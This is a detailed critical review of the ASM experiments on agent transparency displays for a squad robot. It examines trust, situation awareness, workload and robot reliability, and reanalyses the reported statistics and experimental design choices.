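| Predicted-status icons | not shown | not shown | 0 |
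| Robot's own marker | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Route markers | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of group 2 named the zones. In group 3, whose display had the same zones and more, 12 of the 15 students named the current-status icons and nobody named either of the two elements that only their display had. This result is among the firmer ones in the experiment, although Boyce and colleagues treat it as qualitative. In after-the-fact comparisons of groups 2 and 3, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p of about 0.03 for naming the status icons and about 0.01 for naming the zones.

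Boyce and colleagues suggest that students who had a great deal of information fell back on the simplest part of it. They propose a similar explanation for the trust scores, in which people trust a fuller display more than a minimal one, but most trust a display that shows only what they feel they need. As support, they cite work in preparation at their laboratory, in which people with a lot of information also returned to the baseline during route planning. This work is probably *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, which Wright, Boyce and colleagues published in December 2015.

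A related pattern appeared with RoboLeader, the software agent for managing several robots. For a dissertation, Wright (2016) had participants supervise a convoy of three vehicles and reroute it with RoboLeader's help. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports two experiments on this kind of task. In one, participants knew little about the alternative route. Those given a reason for each suggested change, such as dense fog ahead, chose routes better and were less complacent than those given only the suggestion. When the message also included the age of the information, for instance one hour, people did about as badly as with no reason. The review attributes this to the ambiguity of the age, since participants could not easily tell what an hour-old report of fog implied.

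That makes the overload explanation plausible, but the students' scores in the ASM experiment fit it poorly. Only three members of group 3 named the zones, yet the group counted hazards and identified the last one at least as accurately as group 2 did. They must still have been reading the zones on the map, even though their opinion of what was useful had moved back toward the status icons.

The task itself may also explain the result for the predicted-status icons. None of the probes required a forecast, the icons described only the end of the scenario, and participants could do nothing about a bad outcome, so the students had good reason to ignore them. A soldier on patrol who learned that the battery would be red by the rally point could turn the robot around or take some of its load. The result therefore gives little reason to leave projections off a soldier's display, though it does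 suggest that people ignore a projection when nothing they have to do depends on it.

This cannot account for the drop in the number of students who named the zones, because groups 2 and 3 answered the same probes. Fading the uncertain zones may have made the whole layer seem less dependable. Some members of group 3 may also have written "status icons" to mean both sets. Boyce and colleagues looked for further comments from group 3 about either set and found none. They recommend making the two sets less similar in future. Because group 3 received projections and uncertainty together, the experiment cannot show which of them caused the difference. The researchers separated them in the second experiment.

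### The authors' conclusion and the pilot label

Boyce and colleagues conclude that straightforward displays increased operators' trust in the agent. Their evidence is a rise of three and a half points in one of the three groups, on a questionnaire about automation in general. They add that well-designed elements can increase understanding without decreasing performance. They measured both understanding and performance only with the SA probes, and the scores did not increase.

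In the abstract, the researchers write that the SA probes produced no significant differences, which is hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.014 in their results. They still claim there that the research demonstrates the potential of such displays to improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness. In the discussion, they interpret the lack of differences to mean that designers can add information about an agent's reasoning without affecting people's understanding. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. With 15 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, or 10 to 20 percentage points on most of these probes.

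In their list of limitations, the researchers call the sample inadequate and write that the results would serve best as a pilot for later work. They also note that they could have detected smaller effects by having each participant use every display. The experiment was useful as a pilot. It exposed the problem with the probes, gave a first warning about two sets of icons that looked alike, and raised the possibility that a moderate amount of information works best.

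### Two conference papers from the same year

The four authors also published two conference papers in 2015. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) measured trust in three groups before and after they watched a robot. They write that participants who received more transparency information reported higher trust. In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015) had participants supervise a robot in simulated urban settings with one of three levels of information. They conclude that transparency let people calibrate their trust without excessive workload but did not improve their situation awareness.

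Both papers most likely draw on the experiment with 45 students. They share its team, year and three-level design, and Selkowitz and colleagues also found no benefit for SA. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes the experiment with an unreliable robot as the third and last in the ASM project. The comparison of four displays published in 2016 and 2017 was the second, which leaves only one in 2015. This evidence is not proof, because neither abstract gives a sample size or statistic to compare with the report, and the report doesn't mention urban settings.

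The three publications should count as one experiment until someone shows otherwise. A reviewer who relied on the abstracts could record two findings that transparency increased trust, but in the fuller account, trust fell slightly in the group that saw the most information. The Army researchers' 2018 review of the ASM work includes results only from the second experiment.

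## A second experiment comparing four displays during a watch for threats

In the second ASM experiment, 60 participants monitored the robot while also watching a simulated environment for threats. Each participant used four versions of the redesigned display with the transparency module. The researchers could compare each person's answers across displays, so differences in how much people already trusted robots mattered much less than in the first experiment. They also tested projections and uncertainty on separate displays.

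Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues first reported the results in a 2016 conference paper, *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*. Selkowitz and colleagues' 2017 journal article almost certainly covers the same experiment. Both papers describe four displays built from the SAT levels and report more trust, better SA and no difference in workload. Bhaskara's 2017 review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, reports that participants in the conference paper's experiment also had to spot a target object in the environment, which matches the threat watch in the journal article. The Army team cites both papers for a single second-year experiment. The journal article adds measures of usability, cognitive processing and people's confidence in their own SA, but the two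 papers count as one piece of evidence.

Bhaskara's review covers five transparency experiments and leaves out the first ASM experiment. Of those five, only this one measured SA.

### Watching the robot and its surroundings

The participants watched for threats through a video feed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes monitoring the robot as the main task in the ASM studies and the threat watch as a secondary one. Participants never had to intervene. A soldier would have the opposite priorities, because he has to look for the enemy first and can only glance at the robot. People who gave the robot most of their attention could read its display more easily than he could.

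The robot followed a route with obstacles and reacted to each one, for example by going around it. During these encounters the simulation paused and participants answered SA probes modeled on the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). According to Bhaskara, the probes covered the robot's status (perception), its reasoning (comprehension) and the projected outcomes of its actions (projection). Because the robot in the first experiment had no decisions to explain, the second was a fairer test of a display that explains decisions.

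The four displays were cumulative. The Level 1 display showed the robot's current state and surroundings, the 1+2 display added the top motivator, the 1+2+3 display added the predictions, and the uncertainty display added the faint markings. One, two or three red squares meant low, moderate or severe use of a resource. When the robot could not determine a hazard's exact location, the uncertainty display showed a larger, fainter area around it.

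The researchers counterbalanced the displays, giving them to different people in different orders so that practice and tiredness would not favor any one display. Order can still affect the results, because someone who starts with a fuller display can learn that detours usually take extra time and energy, and can then predict those losses when a later display no longer shows them. Such learning would make the displays look more alike than they are. People who see all four versions may also guess that the researchers expect more from the fuller ones, which would widen the differences in trust ratings. Comparing only each participant's first display would avoid both problems, but it would leave only about 15 people per display, as few as in the first experiment.

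### Better answers once the display showed projections

The table combines the comparisons Bhaskara describes, the effect sizes in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, and the usability result in the journal article.

| Measure | Significant differences | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (Level 1 SA) | None | |
| Comprehension (Level 2 SA) | 1+2+3 above 1+2 | 0.061 |
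| Projection (Level 3 SA) | 1+2+3 above 1 and above 1+2 | probably 0.066 |
| Trust | 1+2+3 above 1 and above 1+2 | 0.097 |
| Workload | None | |
| Usability | None | |

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in scores that goes with the difference between displays. In the 2018 review, the figures 0.061 and 0.066 both appear in a sentence about comprehension, and the following sentence, about projection, has no figure. The second number has most likely slipped out of place. A rough calculation supports this. With 60 people and four displays, and if these are partial eta squared values, which leave out steady differences between people, the test statistic is:

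F = η² / (1 − η²) × (177 / 3)

This gives 3.8 for comprehension, 4.2 for projection and 6.3 for trust, with p-values of about 0.011, 0.007 and less than 0.001. All three are significant, as the researchers report. If 0.066 instead described only the comparison between the 1+2+3 and 1+2 displays, the p-value would be about 0.046, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the six possible pairs of displays.

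On this reading, the effects are modest. Once steady differences between people are set aside, the choice of display accounts for about 10 percent of the remaining variation in trust and 6 or 7 percent in the two kinds of SA. The review gives no average scores with these figures, so we can't tell from them how many more questions a person answered correctly with one display than with another.

The comprehension result is the most surprising because adding the motivator icon, which shows the robot's reason, did not detectably improve answers about the robot's reasoning. Scores were higher only when the display also showed the predicted outcome. The 1+2+3 display was significantly better than the 1+2 display but did not differ significantly from the Level 1 display, which had no motivator icon.

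One possible explanation is that people could already work out the robot's reason from the Level 1 display. If the screen shows an obstacle ahead and a plan to go around it, the motivator adds little. Another possible explanation is that the predicted outcome helps people interpret the motivator. Suppose the robot goes around a fallen tree to avoid damage, and the display shows a damage icon beside the plan. A participant may wonder whether the robot is already damaged or is trying to avoid damage. If a clock with a red square then appears, the participant can see that the robot is giving up time, which makes sense if it is protecting itself. The researchers did not test either explanation, and the second is a conjecture from the pattern of scores.

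The projection result is easier to explain and less informative. The 1+2+3 display showed the robot's predictions and the two simpler displays did not, so the comparison partly repeats a problem from the first experiment, where only some displays gave participants the information they needed to answer certain probes. The comprehension result is less affected by this problem because the 1+2 and 1+2+3 displays both showed the motivator.

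All four displays showed the robot's current status, so the added icons could only have distracted people from it. The experiment found no difference in perception between the displays, and so no sign that the icons were distracting.

### Trust, and the effect of showing uncertainty

Selkowitz and colleagues measured trust with a modified version of a questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. They were interested in what they call history-based trust, which changes as a person works with an agent. The questionnaire suited the experiment better than the first experiment's 11-item scale about automation in general.

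Trust was highest with the 1+2+3 display, which showed the robot's predictions. As with comprehension, the motivator alone made no detectable difference. The researchers varied the display but not the robot's reliability, so the higher score does not show that trust was better calibrated.

Trust was slightly but not significantly lower with the uncertainty display than with the 1+2+3 display, and it was not significantly higher than with the Level 1 or 1+2 display. Comprehension and projection followed the same pattern. As an invented example, suppose average trust is 5.0 with the Level 1 display, 5.4 with the 1+2+3 display and 5.2 with the uncertainty display, and the experiment can detect only differences of 0.3 or more. It would detect the difference between the Level 1 and 1+2+3 displays, but not the difference between the uncertainty display and either of them. In this example, showing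 uncertainty may have changed nothing, or it may have cancelled half the gain from showing projections.

Researchers have interpreted this result differently. The Army team's 2018 review concludes that the extra detail was not necessary for situation awareness in this task. Bhaskara goes further and takes the result as a sign that too much information may overwhelm the operator. The data fit the Army team's conclusion better, because people overwhelmed by the uncertainty display would probably have reported more workload or done worse on the perception probes, and the participants did neither.

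The scoring of the probes could partly explain why people using the uncertainty display did not score significantly higher than people using the Level 1 display on questions about projected outcomes. The uncertainty display showed the robot's predictions, which should have made those questions easier. But a participant who sees one solid and one faint square beside the battery could reasonably answer that the robot will lose either one level of energy or two. Unless the probe allows for a range, someone who understands the display perfectly can still be marked wrong.

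As in the first experiment, participants had no decision to make. Information about uncertainty is most useful to someone who can prepare for more than one outcome, but participants could only notice the faint square and go on watching.

A small drop in trust could even be appropriate, since Chen and colleagues argued in 2014 that trust should follow reliability. To test this, the researchers would need to compare trust in individual predictions, rather than overall trust in each display, with how often those predictions came true. For instance, people should trust a forecast with two solid squares more than one with a faint square if forecasts with two solid squares come true more often.

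When the robot predicts one loss and rates another as possible, the 1+2+3 display, which doesn't show uncertainty, has to present the second loss as certain or leave it out. Either way, the forecast looks more certain than it is. People may therefore have trusted this display partly because it hid the robot's uncertainty.

The experiment separated uncertainty from projection but combined two kinds of uncertainty. The faint squares showed uncertainty about the robot's future resources, and the larger areas around hazards showed uncertainty about what was already there. A soldier might want to know that the robot is unsure where an enemy is but have little use for doubts about its battery. The experiment cannot show whether the two kinds had different effects.

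*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports from two studies that trust rose with transparency up to a point and did not rise further when the interface showed uncertainty. The two studies are probably the ASM experiment led by Selkowitz and an experiment led by Kimberly Stowers for IMPACT, the project on defending a base with unmanned vehicles, because both researchers are co-authors of the paper. If so, the paper does not add an independent test of the ASM display. The team also concludes that transparency supports proper calibration of trust. The evidence for that more likely comes from IMPACT, in which the agent sometimes recommended the worse plan and researchers could check whether people rejected it.

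### Why the design cannot test Levels 1 and 3 alone

Adding the motivator to the Level 1 display did not detectably improve SA or trust, whereas adding projections improved both. A display that dropped the motivator and kept Levels 1 and 3 would have fewer icons and might work just as well for a soldier who has little time.

But every participant who saw projections also saw the motivator. The experiment measured what projections add when reasons are already on the screen:

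effect of projections with reasons = score(1+2+3) − score(1+2)

A designer who wants to leave out the reasons needs a different quantity:

effect of projections without reasons = score(1+3) − score(1)

The two quantities are equal only if reasons and projections have independent effects. If the predicted outcome helps people understand the motivator, as the comprehension result may suggest, the second will be smaller than the first, at least for probes about the robot's reasoning. The second could also be larger, because people might pay more attention to the prediction when they have one fewer icon to read.

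The researchers could have found out with the same number of displays by replacing the uncertainty display with one that showed Levels 1 and 3, which would have given them every combination of reasons and projections. But they would have lost the test of uncertainty, which was a sensible priority because the first experiment had not shown whether projections or uncertainty had put people off.

The 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, which go up to the start of 2021, also all compared displays that ran from less information to more. Such cumulative displays are a natural way to test whether transparency helps, but they are much less suited to deciding which information to remove. In October 2017, Bhaskara noted that nobody had yet tested the suggestion that Levels 1 and 3 might be enough under time pressure.

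The displays also differed in both the kind and the amount of information they showed. The 1+2+3 display had more icons than the 1+2 display, and some of its advantage in trust could come from looking more complete. A control display with an equal number of less relevant icons would help rule this out. The uncertainty display showed the most information and did not score highest, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because its additions were also the hardest to interpret.

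### Different content under the same level names

Trust rose in the first experiment only among people who saw Levels 1 and 2, and in the second it was highest with Levels 1, 2 and 3. These results may not conflict about the best amount of information, because the researchers had moved information between levels when they redesigned the display.

| Information | First experiment | Second experiment |
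|---|---|---|
| Robot's resources and condition | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Hazards and other conditions nearby | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Robot's interpretation of the squad's actions | Not shown | Level 1 |
| Top motivator | Not shown | Level 2 |
| Predicted effect on resources | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Uncertainty | Level 3, with the predictions | Separate fourth display |

Boyce and colleagues' 1+2 display included hazard zones, so it was at least as similar to the second experiment's Level 1 display as to that experiment's 1+2 display.

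This changes what the two results show about Level 2. The first experiment tested whether people benefit from seeing the hazards that could affect a robot, while the second tested whether people who can already see the hazards also benefit from seeing which consideration decided the robot's action. A soldier might well benefit from the first kind of information but not the second. He would want to know about shelling on the path whether or not it explained the robot's behavior, and once he knew about it, he could guess why the robot had turned.

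Both classifications are defensible. In 2014, Chen and colleagues placed environmental constraints in Level 2 because an agent takes them into account when it plans. But detecting a hazard is also part of the robot's current view of the world, so it fits naturally at Level 1. The difference matters when a reviewer pools results by level, because an average effect of "adding Level 2" across the two experiments would combine the effect of adding a map of hazards with that of adding a single icon.

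For the same reason, the second experiment does not show that uncertainty caused the first experiment's dip in trust. It does make that explanation somewhat more plausible, because projections without uncertainty raised trust. But the projections also now covered the outcome of the robot's actions, and some probe questions were directly about that outcome, so people had much more reason to look at the projections than in the first experiment.

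### Workload, eye movements and the threat watch

Workload did not differ between the four displays. The researchers compared overall scores on the weighted NASA-TLX, which gives more weight to the scales that a participant considers most important for the task. The first experiment compared profiles across subscales, which is a less direct test of whether one display is more demanding than another.

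It was also a more sensitive one. Suppose workload scores varied between people as much as in the first experiment, with a standard deviation of about 17 points out of 100, and a person's scores with two displays had a correlation of 0.7. The standard deviation of the difference between two displays would then be:

17 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 13 points

With 60 people, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points. If the correlation were 0.5, the detectable difference would be about 6 points, and correcting for several comparisons would raise it a little more. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. If each person had used just one display, the researchers would have needed about 200 people per display to detect a 5-point difference as reliably as the second experiment.

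The null result makes a large increase in felt workload unlikely under these conditions, but the experiment could easily have missed an increase of three or four points. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the displays were equally demanding. To show that, the researchers would have to say in advance how large a difference would matter and then establish that the plausible range of differences lies below it.

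The conditions matter as much as the sample size. Workload rises most when two tasks draw on the same mental capacity and together need more than is available, as may happen when a soldier navigates while listening to the radio.

The fuller displays seem to have taken more effort to read. In the journal article, Selkowitz and colleagues report that cognitive processing increased with the higher SAT levels. They most likely measured it with eye tracking. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an ASM experiment in which people's fixations, the periods when the eyes rest on one spot, lasted longer as the display added motivators, predicted outcomes and uncertainty, the same additions as in this experiment.

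Longer fixations can mean that people are thinking about what they see, or that they are struggling to make it out. The better SA scores with the 1+2+3 display favor the first interpretation. The uncertainty display brought no further gain in SA, so people may have spent the extra time trying to decide what a faint square meant.

Van de Merwe and colleagues count the longer fixations as an increase in mental workload, although the questionnaire in the same experiment most likely showed no increase. The questionnaire measured how demanding the task felt, not how long people looked at the display. A soldier may look at the screen for an extra half-second without any strain, but he isn't watching the tree line during that time. The only other experiment in their review that measured the length of fixations, which was not about the ASM, found no significant effect of transparency. Whether transparency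 lengthens fixations may therefore depend on how a designer presents the information.

People might have missed more threats if they looked at the fuller displays for much longer. Van de Merwe and colleagues report little evidence from an ASM experiment that transparency affected how accurately people detected targets. This could be the second experiment, but other ASM studies in their review used the same secondary task. Selkowitz and colleagues do not mention detection rates among the main results in either paper's abstract.

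Even if the finding comes from this experiment, its value depends on how hard the threats were to spot. A person can study the robot's display for three seconds and still find a target that stays in view for ten, but might miss an enemy who crosses a gap between two buildings in one second. A stricter test would make some threats appear briefly while the participant was looking at the display, and would record each person's response times as well as the number of threats they found.

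The second experiment resembled a patrol more than the first did because people had to divide their attention. But they watched a video feed instead of walking over rough ground, and the simulation stopped while they answered questions. Bhaskara wrote in 2017 that researchers still had to find out whether time pressure or extra workload would undermine the effects of transparency.

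## A third experiment with a robot that makes mistakes

In the first two ASM experiments, the researchers changed the display but not the robot's reliability, so they could not tell whether higher trust was deserved. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) reports an experiment in which the robot made mistakes in some conditions. Each participant saw all four combinations of two transparency levels and two reliability levels. Participants looked out for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training area.

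The robot's errors lowered trust and had a lasting effect on how reliable people expected it to be. Showing more of its reasoning made little difference. The paper's abstract and the U.S. Army's announcement of it give the direction of the effects but not their size, the average scores or the number of participants.

### The two displays and the robot's errors

The less transparent display already covered all three SAT levels. According to the Army's announcement, it showed the robot's action, the reason for it and the expected outcome. The more transparent display also showed the underlying logic, in the second row of icons below the transparency module. Since both displays were transparent to some degree, the experiment tested whether more detailed reasoning helps people who already have the basic reason and the expected outcome.

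The squad met various events along the course. The soldiers always responded correctly, but the robot occasionally misinterpreted the situation and did the wrong thing. Cha and colleagues describe a case where the robot mistakes crawling soldiers for soldiers under fire. The second row could show that the robot had detected them lying down, which would make the mistake much easier to understand.

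The robot was wrong whenever its action didn't fit the soldiers' response, so participants could spot its errors fairly easily without reading its reasons. A soldier on patrol can't assume that such a mismatch is an error. If the robot turns off the path, it may have detected shelling that nobody in the squad knows about, and its reasons may be the only way to find out. The experiment may therefore have understated how useful the extra reasoning would be to a soldier who doesn't know whether the robot is right.

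### Effects of reliability and transparency

The table combines the results in the abstract and the announcement.

| Outcome | Effect of robot errors | Effect of showing the underlying logic |
|---|---|---|
| Target detection | No difference | No difference |
| Workload | No difference | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference | No difference |
| Trust | Lower | Higher, but only for collecting or filtering information |
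| Expected future reliability | Lower | None reported |
| Confidence in one's own reliability rating | Lower | None reported |
| Ratings as animate, likable, intelligent and safe | Lower | None reported |

The target detection and workload results show no sign that the second row distracted people or made the task feel harder. But the experiment did not vary time pressure, and participants watched the squad on a screen instead of moving with it. Without the sample size, we also can't tell how large an effect the researchers could have missed.

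The SA result is consistent with the second experiment, in which SA improved when the display added projections. Both displays in the third experiment had projections, so participants may already have had what they needed to answer the probes. SA was no worse with the unreliable robot, which suggests that trust fell because people saw the robot make mistakes, not because they lost track of what it was doing.

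The four impressions in the last row match scales in the Godspeed questionnaire, which the researchers most likely used. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a series of ratings between opposite descriptions of a robot. People could reasonably think a robot less intelligent or less safe after it misreads a situation, but the lower ratings for likability and animacy are harder to justify as judgments of its competence. They suggest that an error worsened people's general impression of the robot, which could also have affected their answers about trust.

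Wright and colleagues conclude that reliability may influence people's perceptions of the robot more than transparency does. Chen (2021) makes a similar point about trust in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a briefing on research based on the SAT model. But the comparison depends on how much Wright and colleagues changed each factor. They added only one row of icons to an already informative display, whereas the robot's errors were plainly visible. An error once in a hundred events might have reduced trust less than a display that showed nothing at all. The experiment therefore shows only that these particular errors mattered more than this additional reasoning.

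The same team's 2022 report, by Wright and colleagues, cites the third experiment and a 2019 paper led by Shan Lakhmani as evidence that people trust a more transparent agent more and see it as more intelligent and animate. The abstract of the 2020 paper does not report this, and the announcement reports greater trust in only one of the robot's functions. The broader claim may rest mainly on the 2019 paper. The citation also leaves out the third experiment's main finding, which is about reliability.

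### Recovery after an error

After participants saw an error, they continued to rate the robot's reliability lower even if it made no more mistakes. According to the U.S. Army's announcement, these ratings slowly improved, but for the rest of the trials participants' confidence in their ratings stayed lower than that of people who had never seen an error.

Slow recovery is not necessarily an overreaction. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate how often something will succeed from a short record:

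estimated reliability = (correct responses + 1) / (all responses + 2)

The table applies this rule to an invented record. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate, which measures how unsure a careful observer should be.

| What the observer has seen | Estimated reliability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct responses | 86% | 12 points |
| The same 5, then 1 error | 75% | 14 points |
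| The same 6, then 6 correct responses | 86% | 9 points |
| 12 correct responses and no error | 93% | 7 points |

One error cancels the effect of six later successes, so even an ideal observer's rating would recover slowly. After 12 events, this observer's uncertainty would be 9 points, compared with 7 for someone who had seen no errors. Part of the confidence gap that the Army describes is therefore expected. It would be more surprising if people's confidence did not grow as the robot's correct responses accumulated, since in the example the uncertainty falls from 14 points to 9.

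Real observers may also doubt the robot because an error reveals a kind of situation it misreads, and they may not know how often that situation will occur. If the robot mistakes crawling for taking cover, its reliability depends on how many obstacles the squad has to crawl under. The second row of icons could help people identify such situations, but nothing in the announcement indicates that it restored their confidence.

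If ASM participants saw only a few events after an error, the experiment may also have ended before their confidence could recover. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Desai and colleagues in which operators adjusted their trust to a robot's observed reliability within about 20 interactions. How accurately they adjusted it depended on how clear the feedback was.

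The comparison with people who "never saw an error" is puzzling, because every participant in a within-subject experiment sees the unreliable robot at some point. The researchers may have compared people who had already seen an error with those who had not yet seen one.

The lasting effect of errors also complicates the design, because it can make the experiment underestimate how much errors damage trust. Suppose people give a reliable robot a trust score of 6 before they have seen any errors and 5 afterwards, and give an unreliable robot 4. If the researchers use every order of the four conditions equally often, two thirds of the reliable robot's ratings will come after people have seen an unreliable robot. The reliable robot's average will be about 5.3, and the measured effect of reliability will be 1.3 points instead of 2.

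Participants watched several soldier-robot teams, so they may have carried their distrust from one robot to the next. This would be sensible if they thought the robots shared software, because a platoon that sees one robot mistake crawling for an attack should expect the same mistake from other robots of the same model. It would be harder to justify if they thought the robots were unrelated.

### Testing whether transparency calibrates trust

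The 2014 prediction that trust would match reliability has two parts. One is that people trust an unreliable robot less, and in the third experiment they did. The other is that transparency helps them do so. If it does, the gap in trust between a reliable and an unreliable robot should be wider with the more transparent display:

change in gap = [trust(reliable, more) − trust(unreliable, more)] − [trust(reliable, less) − trust(unreliable, less)]

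"More" and "less" refer to how much reasoning the display shows. The next table shows three possible results, with invented trust scores out of 7.

| Possible result | Reliable, less | Reliable, more | Unreliable, less | Unreliable, more | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust follows reliability more closely | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Trust rises equally for both robots | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
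| Explanations cushion the effect of errors | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Average trust rises by half a point in the second case. A researcher who looked only at that average might call the display a success, although people are no better at telling the two robots apart. In the third case, average trust rises by a quarter of a point because people become more forgiving of the unreliable robot.

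Neither the abstract nor the announcement reports an interaction between transparency and reliability. According to the announcement, reliability determined trust, perceptions and expected reliability however transparent the robot was. This fits best with transparency having little or no effect on the gap in trust between the reliable and unreliable robot. People adjusted their trust in the right direction by watching what the robot did, and seeing more of its reasoning apparently did not make the adjustment more accurate.

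The result is only weak evidence against the prediction. Both displays were already transparent by the standard of the SAT model, and people could tell from the soldiers' behavior when the robot was wrong. A change in the gap is also harder to detect than an average difference between displays. If every trust score is equally noisy, the change in the gap has twice the standard error, so detecting a change of the same size takes about four times as many participants.

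A lower trust score for the unreliable robot doesn't show that people trusted it the right amount, either. If the robot responds correctly to eight events out of ten, someone who expects it to be right half the time was right to lower their trust but lowered it too much. Researchers can compare participants' expectations about future reliability with the robot's record, whereas a trust score of 4 out of 7 has no matching figure for the robot.

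For the same reason, the higher trust in the second experiment could be good or bad, because people may have trusted the robot too little with the simpler displays or too much with the fuller one. In the briefing, Chen mentions that projections may lead people to overtrust an unreliable agent. The third experiment could not test this because both of its displays included projections.

### The one gain in trust from extra reasoning

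The more transparent display raised trust only in how the robot collected or filtered information. This wording matches one part of a survey in the same team's 2022 report. The survey asks separately about trust in four functions of the robot, much as one questionnaire in the first experiment did. The researchers most likely used this survey or an earlier version of it in the third experiment.

Julia Wright suggested in the U.S. Army's announcement that in-depth information may mitigate some effects of unreliable automation for specific tasks. By the standard of calibration, this is a benefit only if the robot deserved more trust in that function. It did in the crawling example, where the robot correctly detected that the soldiers were lying down but wrongly inferred that they were under fire. Someone who saw the second row of icons could reasonably trust the robot's sensors more while still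 doubting its conclusions.

On this interpretation, the extra reasoning improved the calibration of trust in each function, which a single overall trust score would hide. To test this, the researchers could count the robot's errors for each function and see whether trust in that function matched its error count. They could also have the robot fail to detect something. The more transparent display should then lower trust in the robot's ability to gather information.

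The gain may also be due to chance. If the researchers tested four independent functions at the usual 0.05 threshold without correcting for the number of tests, they had about a 19 percent chance of finding at least one difference even if the display had no effect. The probability is lower if people who trust one function also tend to trust the others.

### Explaining a mistake and explaining a surprise

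Explanations had a larger effect on trust in another simulated military task. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, trained 82 participants to expect a robot to reach its goal in a particular way, and then had it leave the planned path. The robot either explained the deviation or did not, and the result was either better or worse than the original plan would have produced. Trust fell when the robot gave no explanation and remained stable when it gave one.

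The difference probably arose because an explanation in the experiment by Kox and colleagues could help people tell a malfunction from a better route, while ASM participants could already see from the soldiers' behavior that the robot had made a mistake. The two experiments had more similar findings on how outcomes affected trust. Kox and colleagues found that a good or bad result affected trust consistently whether or not the robot explained itself. An explanation can prevent distrust that comes from misunderstanding a sound decision, but there is less reason to expect it to protect trust after a bad one. Kox and colleagues describe a drop in trust after a real error as logical and useful.

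Communication can also lead people to trust a robot more than its performance warrants. *The Journey or the Destination* cites an experiment in which participants preferred an expressive robot that made errors to a more efficient one. In that experiment, reported in *Believing in BERT* (2016), people gave the expressive robot significantly higher trust ratings than an error-prone robot that communicated less, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the more reliable robot. One participant thought the robot seemed sad when it wasn't given a job, although there was no reason to infer this. Such goodwill may be harmless toward a household helper, but a soldier on patrol who likes a robot and forgives its mistakes may follow it into danger.

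### Trust ratings and decisions to overrule

In the third experiment, participants observed and rated the robot but did not control it. The questionnaires measured how much participants trusted the robot, but the researchers could not check whether people with low trust would have stopped it or people with high trust would have followed it.

Researchers can check whether people accept an agent's correct plans and reject its wrong ones only if people have a choice. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports an experiment in which participants had that choice. An agent recommended plans for missions with several unmanned vehicles. In each block of eight missions, it was wrong three times because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. Someone who always accepted its advice would be right on five of the eight missions.

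Even the number of times a person accepts the advice is not enough to measure calibration. One person might accept the five correct recommendations and reject the three wrong ones, while another accepts two correct recommendations and all three wrong ones. Both accept five recommendations and might report the same trust, but the first makes the right choice all eight times and the second only twice.

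In that experiment, trust and performance both rose with transparency while the agent's error rate stayed the same. The better performance suggests that people used the additional information to tell good advice from bad, and had good reason to value an agent whose mistakes they could catch. Without the performance results, their higher trust might look like overtrust. ASM participants had no opportunity to catch mistakes in this way, so higher trust in their robot would be harder to interpret.

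Decisions also depend on what is at stake. Suppose the robot takes evasive action and a soldier has to decide whether to take cover too. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, taking cover makes sense when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of ignoring an attack)

If ignoring a real attack is 19 times as bad as taking cover for nothing, a soldier should take cover whenever he thinks the chance of an attack is above 5 percent. He should still do so if several errors by the robot lower his estimate from 90 percent to 40 percent. If he is choosing between two paths and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and the same drop in trust should change his decision. Soldiers with the same low trust score on a questionnaire could therefore follow the robot in one situation and overrule it in another. A soldier who has no time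 to check might also follow a robot he distrusts.

In their 2022 experiment, Wright and colleagues gave people a way to correct a robot. When someone entered an area that the team was guarding, the robot asked whether it had correctly identified the person and what the person was doing. Participants could confirm its assessment or reject it and choose from three alternatives, one of which was always right. They earned two points for confirming a correct assessment or for replacing a wrong one with the right alternative, so the scoring rewarded them for relying on the robot only when it was right. Adding a similar choice to the third ASM experiment would have shown whether the second row of icons helped people catch mistakes, even if the icons barely changed their trust ratings.

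### Which tasks call for the robot's reasoning

Wright attributes the mixed results to the value of transparency varying with the situation. "Earlier studies suggest that context matters," she said in the U.S. Army's announcement. She called for research into which tasks require a deeper understanding of an agent's reasoning, and how deep, and said designers should then fit the information to the task.

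The third experiment gives this view only limited support. Trust increased for one of the robot's functions, collecting or filtering information, but all participants had the same task throughout. A direct test would have some participants report what the robot was doing and others decide whether to follow it, with both groups using both displays. The plan icon might be enough for reporting, but a participant deciding whether to take cover would benefit from knowing whether the robot had heard a shot or had only detected soldiers lying down.

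## Studies with soldiers and with people on the move

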